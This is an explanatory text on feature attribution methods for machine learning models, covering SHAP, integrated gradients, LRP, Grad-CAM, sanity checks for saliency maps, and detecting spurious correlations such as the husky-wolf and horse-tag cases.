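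TreeSHAP is much faster but works only for models built from decision trees, such as random forests. A tree has a limited number of branches, and training records how many examples went down each one. TreeSHAP uses these counts to calculate the value of a coalition. Suppose a tree splits first on the park and then on the cat ban, and predicts a price of 330 for apartments near a park without a ban and 300 for those with one. If 30% of the training apartments near a park had a ban, the value of a coalition that includes the park but not the ban is 0.7 × 330 + 0.3 × 300 = 321. This calculation requires no invented apartments or repeated predictions. Many coalitions also lead to the same branches, so the algorithm can process them together, and its running time grows with the size of the tree instead of the number of coalitions. For a forest, additivity allows TreeSHAP to compute the values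 for each tree separately and average them.

### Changing the reference apartment

Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction, but the reference has to be chosen separately. Suppose the second reference is an apartment of 60 square metres with no park and a cat ban. Its predicted price is 100 + 180 − 10 = 270, so the explained apartment is now 30 more expensive than the reference.

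| | First reference | Second reference | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference price | 310 | 270 | 290 |
| Area | −60 | −30 | −45 |
| Park | +70 | +60 | +65 |
| Cat ban | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Sum | −10 | +30 | +10 |

The cat ban gets zero because both apartments ban cats. The park gets +60, the amount it adds when cats are banned, and no interaction is left to divide. The same model can give a correct answer both to an owner who asks why the apartment is so cheap and to one who asks why it is so expensive.

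The last column is the explanation for a reference dataset of these two apartments. If missing features are filled in from randomly chosen rows of a dataset, the Shapley values are the average of the values computed with each row separately. A typical SHAP explanation therefore averages over comparisons with many apartments, some of them quite unlike the one being explained. Neither reference apartment has the average price of 290. Kumar and colleagues point out that in general there may be no real case with the average prediction, so a person who asks for an explanation may never have expected that outcome.

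### Explaining a home by a comparable home

Estate agents usually value a home by finding similar ones that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) uses the same principle to explain a model's predictions. Its pairwise Shapley values compare each home with a single real home. The paper tries three ways of choosing that home: at random, by a general measure of similarity, or by criteria that matter to appraisers, such as location, size and date of sale.

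Their data cover more than 560,000 home sales in King County, Washington, between 1999 and 2023. They trained a random forest on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and tested it on those from December 2023, where its median error was 10.6% of the price. For one home of 1,360 square feet, standard methods gave widely different contributions for floor area. KernelSHAP with a sample of the training data gave −$97,000, and a method that accounts for correlations gave −$316,000. The reader can't tell from either number what floor area the home is being compared with. The pairwise explanation compares it with a specific home. Having 430 square feet less than that comparable home lowered the prediction by $27,000, and a traffic noise level two units lower raised it by $38,000.

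To put the methods on a common scale, Xu and colleagues converted the contributions for floor area into dollars per square foot for 500 pairs of homes:

| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with sampled homes | $172 | $239 |
| Sampling that respects correlations | $234 | $244 |
| TreeSHAP | $158 | $235 |
| Pairwise, comparable home | $189 | $139 |
| Pairwise, random home | $191 | $135 |

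The pairwise results vary less, but pairs chosen at random do as well as carefully chosen ones. The improvement on this measure must therefore come from using a single reference home, whether or not it is similar. Similarity did help in another test, where Xu and colleagues checked whether contributions had the expected sign, such as a larger floor area raising the price. The signs were generally correct more often when the two homes were more alike. A similar reference also makes the method less likely to create an implausible mixture of two homes.

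The method is also fast, taking 0.08 seconds per explanation, compared with 1.83 for KernelSHAP with sampled homes and 0.19 for TreeSHAP. Replacing missing features with zeros also took 0.08 seconds, so here too the gain comes from using only one reference. The method could be faster still if it skipped features with the same value in both homes, since these always get zero.

Some of the other advantages that Xu and colleagues report follow from the method's design. For instance, when two homes differ only in floor area, efficiency and the dummy property guarantee that the explanation attributes the whole difference in predicted price to floor area. Xu and colleagues report no test with buyers or appraisers, so their claim that the explanations are more intuitive rests mainly on the resemblance to professional valuation. That resemblance is a real advantage, but two equally suitable comparable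 homes can lead to different explanations, and a seller could pick the more flattering one. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual home may have no suitable comparison.

### Two common misreadings

A Shapley value describes how the existing model uses a feature, not how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without it. Suppose the data included the building's age and cat bans were common in old buildings. A model trained without the ban could use age in its place and predict nearly the same price, but the ban would still have a Shapley value of −20 in the original model.

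A feature's Shapley value also isn't the effect of raising the feature slightly. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2, the full difference from the average. Any change in x would lower this person's score, though the positive Shapley value might lead them to think that a higher x would raise it. *Shapley Values* recommends showing the contributions alongside a plot of how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

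Even the effect of replacing a feature's value with the reference value can differ from its Shapley value. Without the park, the prediction for the apartment would fall by 60, but the park's Shapley value is 70. In a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

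### Are these the right properties?

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values have the four properties but doubt that these make them good explanations. They are most critical of additivity, which a game theory textbook they cite calls "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving dummy features zero and dividing the difference equally among the others. The area, the park and the cat ban would then each get −3.3. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property but gives the owner no useful information.

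In their view, Shapley values can be just as uninformative for models that are not sums. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the smaller feature would double the prediction, while adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it by only 1%.

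Young's 1985 proof, which Lundberg and Lee mention, is a good reply to the first of these points. It derives Shapley values from efficiency, symmetry and a condition similar to consistency, without assuming additivity. Consistency is easier to defend than additivity, and the rule of equal shares violates it. If each square metre added 2 to the price instead of 3, the apartment would be 10 more expensive than the reference and the park's equal share would be +3.3. With 3, the park's share is −3.3, although the model treats parks the same way in both cases.

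The product example is harder to dismiss. Equal shares reasonably explain why the prediction is 1 rather than 0, because the product is zero if either feature is zero. But they do not help someone decide which feature to change, and Young's theorem does not fix that. Kumar and colleagues would use Shapley values only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation, and would otherwise develop methods for particular uses.

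Lundberg and Lee have some evidence that people find Shapley values natural. They asked 52 online participants to divide the $5 among the three men. Another 30 divided a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for one with both and 0 for one with neither. The participants' answers matched SHAP much better than the other methods tested. But both tasks were to divide a total fairly, which is the problem Shapley set out to solve. Neither task tested whether the resulting numbers help anyone judge a prediction or act on it. Kumar and colleagues cite a later experiment by Weerts and colleagues (2019) that found no evidence that SHAP helped users assess whether predictions were correct.

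Three papers from 2023 make a more fundamental objection, based on defining a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that an irrelevant feature can get a larger value than a relevant one in yes/no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* attributes these problems to averaging over all coalitions, some of which it argues should not count in an explanation.

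A feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a model labels an apartment as accessible unless it is on an upper floor without a lift, and the four combinations of floor and lift are equally common. For an upper-floor apartment with a lift, the lift alone guarantees the label, so the floor is irrelevant. The average prediction is 0.75. Knowing only that there is a lift raises it to 1, and knowing only that the apartment is on an upper floor lowers it to 0.5. The Shapley values are +0.375 for the lift and −0.125 for the floor.

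The −0.125 is correct if the question is how the apartment differs from the average one, because being on an upper floor makes the label less likely when nothing is known about the lift. It would mislead someone who wants to know which facts guarantee the label. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which properties one prefers. This answers the charge that Shapley values are simply wrong, but it does little to help users who don't know which question their software is designed to answer.

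A zero for a relevant feature is more serious for anyone looking for faults in a model. Suppose the sickness score were 0 for a patient with both symptoms and still 5 for a patient with only one. Relative to a healthy person, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 5 if it comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of zero for both. Yet curing the cough alone would raise the patient's score from 0 to 5. An auditor who saw only the two zeros would have no reason to look at either symptom, and would miss that the model gives a patient with both the same score as a healthy person.

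## Tracing a prediction through a neural network

LIME and Shapley values may need thousands of predictions to explain a single one. When a neural network's internals are accessible, several methods can explain a prediction with less computation by working backwards from it through the network's calculations to the input. These calculations take place in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

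### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of a model is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To compute slopes for the apartment, we have to let park and cat ban take any value between 0 and 1, even though their real values can only be 0 or 1.

| Feature | Slope | At the apartment | At the reference |
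|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Park | 80 − 20 × cat ban | +60 | +80 |
| Cat ban | −10 − 20 × park | −30 | −10 |

The slopes have different units, +3 per square metre for the area and +60 for a whole park, so comparing them directly would make the area look unimportant. Multiplying each slope by the feature's difference from the reference makes them comparable. Using the slopes at the apartment gives −60, +60 and −30, the same contributions as removing one feature at a time, with the same incorrect total of −30. Using the slopes at the reference gives −60, +80 and −10, the same as adding one feature at a time.

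Backpropagation computes a network's gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output to the input. One backward pass gives the slopes for all features, whereas removing the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time would take 10,000 predictions.

A gradient saliency map displays these slopes as a picture. The method takes an image and a class, such as "bird", and computes the slope of the bird score for every pixel. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change to the image would alter the score most. Many maps show only the size of each slope, so a viewer can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The maps also tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

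The main weakness of gradients is saturation. Suppose a nearby park raises an apartment's price in proportion to the park's size up to one hectare, and extra area adds nothing. For an apartment near a two-hectare park, the slope is zero because a slightly larger or smaller park would not change the price. The gradient therefore gives the park no credit, although the price would be lower without it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a one-unit network whose output levels off in the same way to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement. If an input and its reference differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature should not get zero credit.

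### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, avoids saturation by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. In their notation, x is the input, x′ is the reference (which they call the baseline) and F is the model. The contribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from their reference values to their actual values. For the apartment:

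| α | Area | Park and cat ban | Slope for park | Slope for cat ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | +80 | −10 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 0.25 | +75 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.5 | +70 | −20 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 0.75 | +65 | −25 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | +60 | −30 |

The average slopes are +70 and −20, and both features change by 1, so their contributions are also +70 and −20. The area contributes 3 × (−20) = −60. The three contributions add up to −10, the actual difference in price. This property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, is the same as efficiency for Shapley values. It holds because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives the total change in the function. In the two-hectare park example, the slope is positive for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so the park gets full credit for the increase.

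Software approximates the integral by evaluating the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate it to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the contributions add up to the right total and using more points if they don't. With their formula and 20 points, the apartment's contributions add up to −11.

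### Choosing a baseline

For image networks, the usual baseline is a completely black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and traces of that photograph could then appear in the explanation. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros. No real text corresponds to this baseline, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

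The integrated gradients formula multiplies by each feature's difference from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, even if the network recognises penguins by their black feathers. A white baseline would have the same problem with the white feathers. Integrated gradients can therefore fully account for the difference from a black image and still leave out what a person would consider the main evidence.

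### Why integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ

For the apartment, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give −60, +70 and −20. They agree because the formula only adds and multiplies different features, and both methods divide such products equally among the features. But they evaluate the formula on different inputs. Shapley values use only apartments that take each feature value from one of the two apartments, while integrated gradients use only apartments on the straight line between the two, such as one with 60 square metres, half a park and half a ban.

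The difference appears when the last term of the formula changes from −20 × park × cat ban to −20 × park² × cat ban. All real apartments keep their prices, because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, so the Shapley values stay the same. Integrated gradients, however, now give the park two-thirds of the −20 and the ban one-third, which makes their contributions +66.7 and −16.7. This change depends entirely on how the model prices an apartment with half a park, which a network trained on real listings would never have seen.

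Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If both numbers start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3, the result rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the number that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each number half, because neither can raise the result without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetrical features alike, but they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, have the same desirable properties. The main advantage of integrated gradients is speed, since following even one of the Shapley paths for a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 predictions.

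Such disagreements are common. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats a prediction as a quantity to pass back through the network. Every unit receives some "relevance" from the layer above and divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In its basic form, the rule for one layer is

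Rⱼ = Σₖ [xⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢₖ] × Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the output of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of unit k. The fraction is unit j's share of the total input to unit k. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a small network receives the area as a difference from 70 square metres and predicts the price as a difference from 310:

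output = 3 × area difference + 80 × park − 10 × cat ban − 20 × h, where h = ReLU(park + cat ban − 1)

The hidden unit h is 1 if there is both a park and a ban and 0 otherwise, so the network gives every real apartment the same price as the original formula. For the usual apartment, the output is −60 + 80 − 10 − 20 = −10. LRP passes −60 to the area, +80 to the park, −10 to the ban and −20 to h. The park and the ban each contributed 1 to h, so LRP gives each of them half of h's −20. The result is again −60 for the area, +70 for the park and −20 for the ban.

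However, a network can do the same calculation in a different way. Let n = ReLU(1 − cat ban), which is 1 if cats are allowed, and let h = ReLU(park − n). Every apartment still has the same price, even with half a park or half a ban. But n is 0 for the example apartment, so only the park contributes to h and receives the whole −20. LRP now gives the park +60 and the ban −10.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanation. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because slopes depend only on the function the network computes. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output might not mind if two such networks get different explanations. But an owner who asks why the apartment is cheap would get an answer that depends on which network was used,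 for reasons unrelated to apartments.

LRP's results also depend on the variant of the rule. If positive and negative contributions almost cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so some variants add a small number to the denominator and others give more weight to positive contributions. Users often combine several variants in one network. For ReLU networks without biases, one common variant gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues credit this result to Ancona and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

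### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM traces a prediction back to the grids from the last convolutional layer rather than all the way to the pixels. These grids tend to represent larger patterns, such as a beak or a wheel.

The method takes an image and a class and computes the slope of the class score for every cell of every grid. It averages the slopes over each grid k to get one weight αₖ, and then combines the grids Aᵏ:

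heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose the class is "bird". A beak filter has the value 4 in the top left cell and an average slope of 0.5, and a wheel filter has the value 3 in the bottom right cell and an average slope of −1. The top left cell gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. The bottom right cell gets 3 × (−1) = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a bright patch over the beak.

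The wheel lowered the bird score, but it is missing from the explanation because Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of a class. The heatmap's values also do not add up to the score, and its patches are blurry because the last grids are much coarser than the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation may reveal very little about the network, although the sharper picture looks more convincing.

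### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network has learned, so randomising them should change any explanation of that knowledge. They worked from the layer nearest the output down to the input, computing new maps after each step. This took 17 steps for the Inception v3 image network. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

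The results differed considerably between methods:

- Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights did.
- Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps throughout, even when no learned weights were left.
- Integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the contributions changed almost immediately.

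Another test used networks trained on images of digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output can look much like an explanation, because the edges in a photograph usually include the outline of the object. A developer who judges a heatmap by whether it highlights the bird could therefore approve a method that would highlight the bird for any network.

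### Disputes about measuring similarity

The mixed result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares two maps. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported rank correlations of nearly 1 between maps from trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that the correlations were so high because the paper had ignored the signs of the contributions and counted pixels that always get zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, so with a black baseline they get zero from any network. Sundararajan and Taly show that even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

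After they excluded the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42, so the image itself accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation was zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports results with and without signs for this reason, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports correlations close to zero for integrated gradients as soon as the last layer was random. The attribution values therefore depend on the learned weights. But people look at pictures, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that carelessly made pictures can hide the difference between a trained network and a randomized one.

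*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of a sanity check also depends on the task. Its test images contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed the check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a broader objection. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does badly in the test, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked. They point out that a map of pure noise would get a perfect score because it would be completely different each time, so the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower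 layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip a layer carry most of the signal past the randomised weights, so the output scores hardly change.

Binder and colleagues also covered the most highlighted regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how much the prediction fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients. This test is imperfect too, because the blurred photographs are unlike the training data. Still, the two tests rank the methods so differently that neither can serve as a general measure of quality.

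Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes/no test of whether a map depends on the weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it in roughly this way to test a new method, SEAMS. After complete randomisation, the regions that SEAMS selected in 100 photographs overlapped with the original ones by only 4% on average. This rules out the possibility that SEAMS merely detects edges, but a method that produced random noise would also have passed the test.

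### What contributions cannot tell a user

Even an explanation that depends on the weights may not answer the user's question. A user may want to know how small changes to an input would affect the prediction, for instance whether a slightly larger apartment would have a higher predicted price. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contributions from SHAP or integrated gradients can fail to do better than random guessing at answering such questions.

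The theorem covers all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. The theorem also assumes that the reference includes values outside the range of changes the user is interested in, which is almost always true. Finally, it assumes that the possible models can behave in any given way within that range and follow straight lines of different slopes outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

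A small example shows why the theorem holds. In the apartment model, each square metre adds 3 to the price. A second model could predict the same price at 50 square metres but subtract 3 for each additional square metre up to 52. Its price could then rise steeply enough to match the first model again at 70. Because the two models agree at 50 and 70 square metres, SHAP and integrated gradients attribute −60 to the area in both cases. A user who sees −60 cannot tell whether adding one square metre would raise or lower the predicted price.

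Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such a pair for any contribution and any two behaviours the user wants to distinguish. Any rule for reading contributions must therefore fail for some model. A rule's lowest probability of recognising a rising model and its lowest probability of recognising a falling model add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used contributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did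 well on images.

The experiments are somewhat harsh on SHAP because the test of direction counted a larger positive contribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails for the apartment's area, which has a contribution of −60 but a slope of +3. Dividing the contribution by the difference of −20 square metres gives the correct slope. A more careful reading might have done better on simple models, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that published applications use contributions much as the test does. They cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome.

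The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP and integrated gradients still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and its reference. The gradient reliably gives the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the usual methods work for linear models if read correctly.

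A user can also query the model directly to test, for example, whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, then by Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five randomly chosen queries would detect such an effect for a single feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that can change together, the same approach takes about 20,000 queries. This is practical for an auditor who suspects a particular watermark, but much less useful to someone who doesn't know which of a million pixels to test.

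### Attribution for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers, so each token has one slope per number. Adding up the contributions of a token's numbers gives the token's total contribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to text in 2017, with much smaller models than today's. One network sorted questions by the type of answer they required. The contributions showed that it relied on sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number, but also treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The team also explained each German token from a translation network separately. The token "und" got most of its probability from "and", and "Morgen" from "morning".

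A chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own explanation. Treating the probability of the entire answer as the prediction gives one explanation instead. Features can also be larger than tokens. If a chatbot answers a question using a long document, each paragraph can be a feature, and any method based on removal can measure how much less likely the same answer becomes without it. With 20 paragraphs instead of thousands of tokens, there are far fewer combinations to test, and the remaining text is still readable. But if two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, as with the balcony and the terrace.

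Some language models also calculate attention weights, which control how much information one token takes from another. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that these weights give an incomplete picture, because attention is only one of several routes by which an input token can influence the output. The weights are tempting to use as explanations because the network already computes them.

### A model's own stated reasons

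One can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The model predicts this reply token by token, just as it predicted the answer. An attribution method calculates its numbers from the model's slopes or from its responses to changed inputs, but a chatbot does no such calculation when it writes that it recommended an apartment because of the park. The stated reason may be accurate, or it may only resemble the reasons that people give for similar recommendations in the training data.

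Testing a model's stated reasons requires changing the input. Suppose the prompt mentions that the user's boss likes the apartment. If deleting this remark reverses the recommendation, the remark influenced the answer, and a list of reasons that mentions only the park is incomplete. If deleting the park makes no difference, the stated reason is doubtful, although the model might have relied on another feature only once the park was gone. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer needs the same test. The written steps can affect the answer, because the model takes them as input as it continues, but they may leave out other parts of the prompt that also affect it.

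## Finding faulty behaviour and biased data

Changing the input can test a chatbot's stated reasons, and it can also test a suspicion that an attribution has raised about any other model. Developers who use explanations to find faults follow roughly five steps. Take the price estimator from earlier that relies on which agency uploaded a listing:

1. Choose some predictions to inspect, such as those with large errors or a varied sample of listings.
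2. Compute attributions. One listing gets −60 for its area, +70 for a park and +40 for the agency.
3. Look for a feature that should not matter, or that has the wrong effect. The agency is not part of the apartment, so the +40 is suspicious.
4. Confirm the suspicion. Change only the agency and run the model again, then compare the model's estimates with sales from another city or a later year.
5. Repair the data or the model, for example by deleting the agency field and retraining.

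For the third step, *Goals of Interpretability* gives some typical clues. If a feature's effect contradicts what experts know, someone may have switched two classes when preparing the data. If the model ignores a feature that experts consider important, the data processing may contain a mistake. But a surprising feature is not always a fault. If the agency only handles renovated apartments, its name is useful information as long as that remains true.

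In the fourth step, changing the agency tests whether the explanation is right about the model, while new sales data show whether the model's reliance on the agency leads to wrong prices.

### Why a good test score can hide a fault

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. But held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so they tend to have the same flaws.

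Suppose the agency's apartments sold for 40,000 euros more than similar ones because most were renovated, but the data do not record renovation. A model that uses the agency's name will then predict the held-out prices better than one that ignores it, so the fault raises the test score. If the agency later takes on unrenovated apartments, the model will overprice each by 40,000 euros. The agency's name is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people will use the model.

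Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that neural networks are prone to learning spurious correlations because they tend to prefer simple signals, such as a background texture or a watermark, to more meaningful but complex ones. Average accuracy also hides faults that affect few cases. If a watermark gives the right answer for 95% of test photographs, a model that uses only the watermark can score 95% and still get every photograph wrong where the watermark is misleading.

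Sometimes the data contain information that will not exist when the model is used. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Few people would notice this by reading the records, but an attribution would list the ID among the reasons for a prediction.

Researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictors" for models that succeed through spurious signals, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

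### Words that identified a newsgroup

Ribeiro and colleagues found a Clever Hans predictor when they trained a classifier on 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of internet discussion posts. The classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled about 94% of held-out posts correctly. However, LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the headers was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

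To confirm the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing by hand many of the words that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that was useful outside the posts. A developer who relied on accuracy on the held-out posts would still have chosen it. The cleaned classifier also did much worse on web pages than on posts, so header words can't account for the whole drop. Some of it may reflect differences between web pages and discussion posts.

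Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to choose which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six posts with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers. The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did better with LIME than with the simpler method of deleting influential words one at a time.

They also did better with posts chosen by an algorithm than with random ones. The algorithm gives each word an importance score based on its LIME coefficients across all the posts. It then selects posts one by one, each time taking the one whose explanation adds new words with the highest total importance. One post with "Posting" in its explanation is enough, so the algorithm can select other posts that reveal different problems.

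In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten explained posts and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new workers then continued from each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more from each of those that resulted, which produced 250 classifiers. Each took about 11 minutes of human work and had about 200 words deleted. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete, and at least half of them chose 174 of the 200.

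These results are encouraging, but it helped that anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. A list of influential genes or sensor readings would have been harder to clean up.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

To test their method, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty image classifier. They used 20 training pictures in which all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

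The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions. Eight were correct, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the pictures again with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had led to each prediction, and answered the same questions.

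| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have worked out the pattern from the two mistakes alone, as 12 had already done. The fault was also unusually obvious, since the classifier depended almost entirely on the background. Later researchers have run controlled tests with less obvious faults.

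### A horse classifier that looked for a photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. Using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, they compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small visual patterns in different areas of a picture. The two models scored almost the same at recognising horses, 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier, where 100 means that a model ranks every horse picture above every picture without a horse.

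Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but often the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner with the photographer's or website's name, and the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

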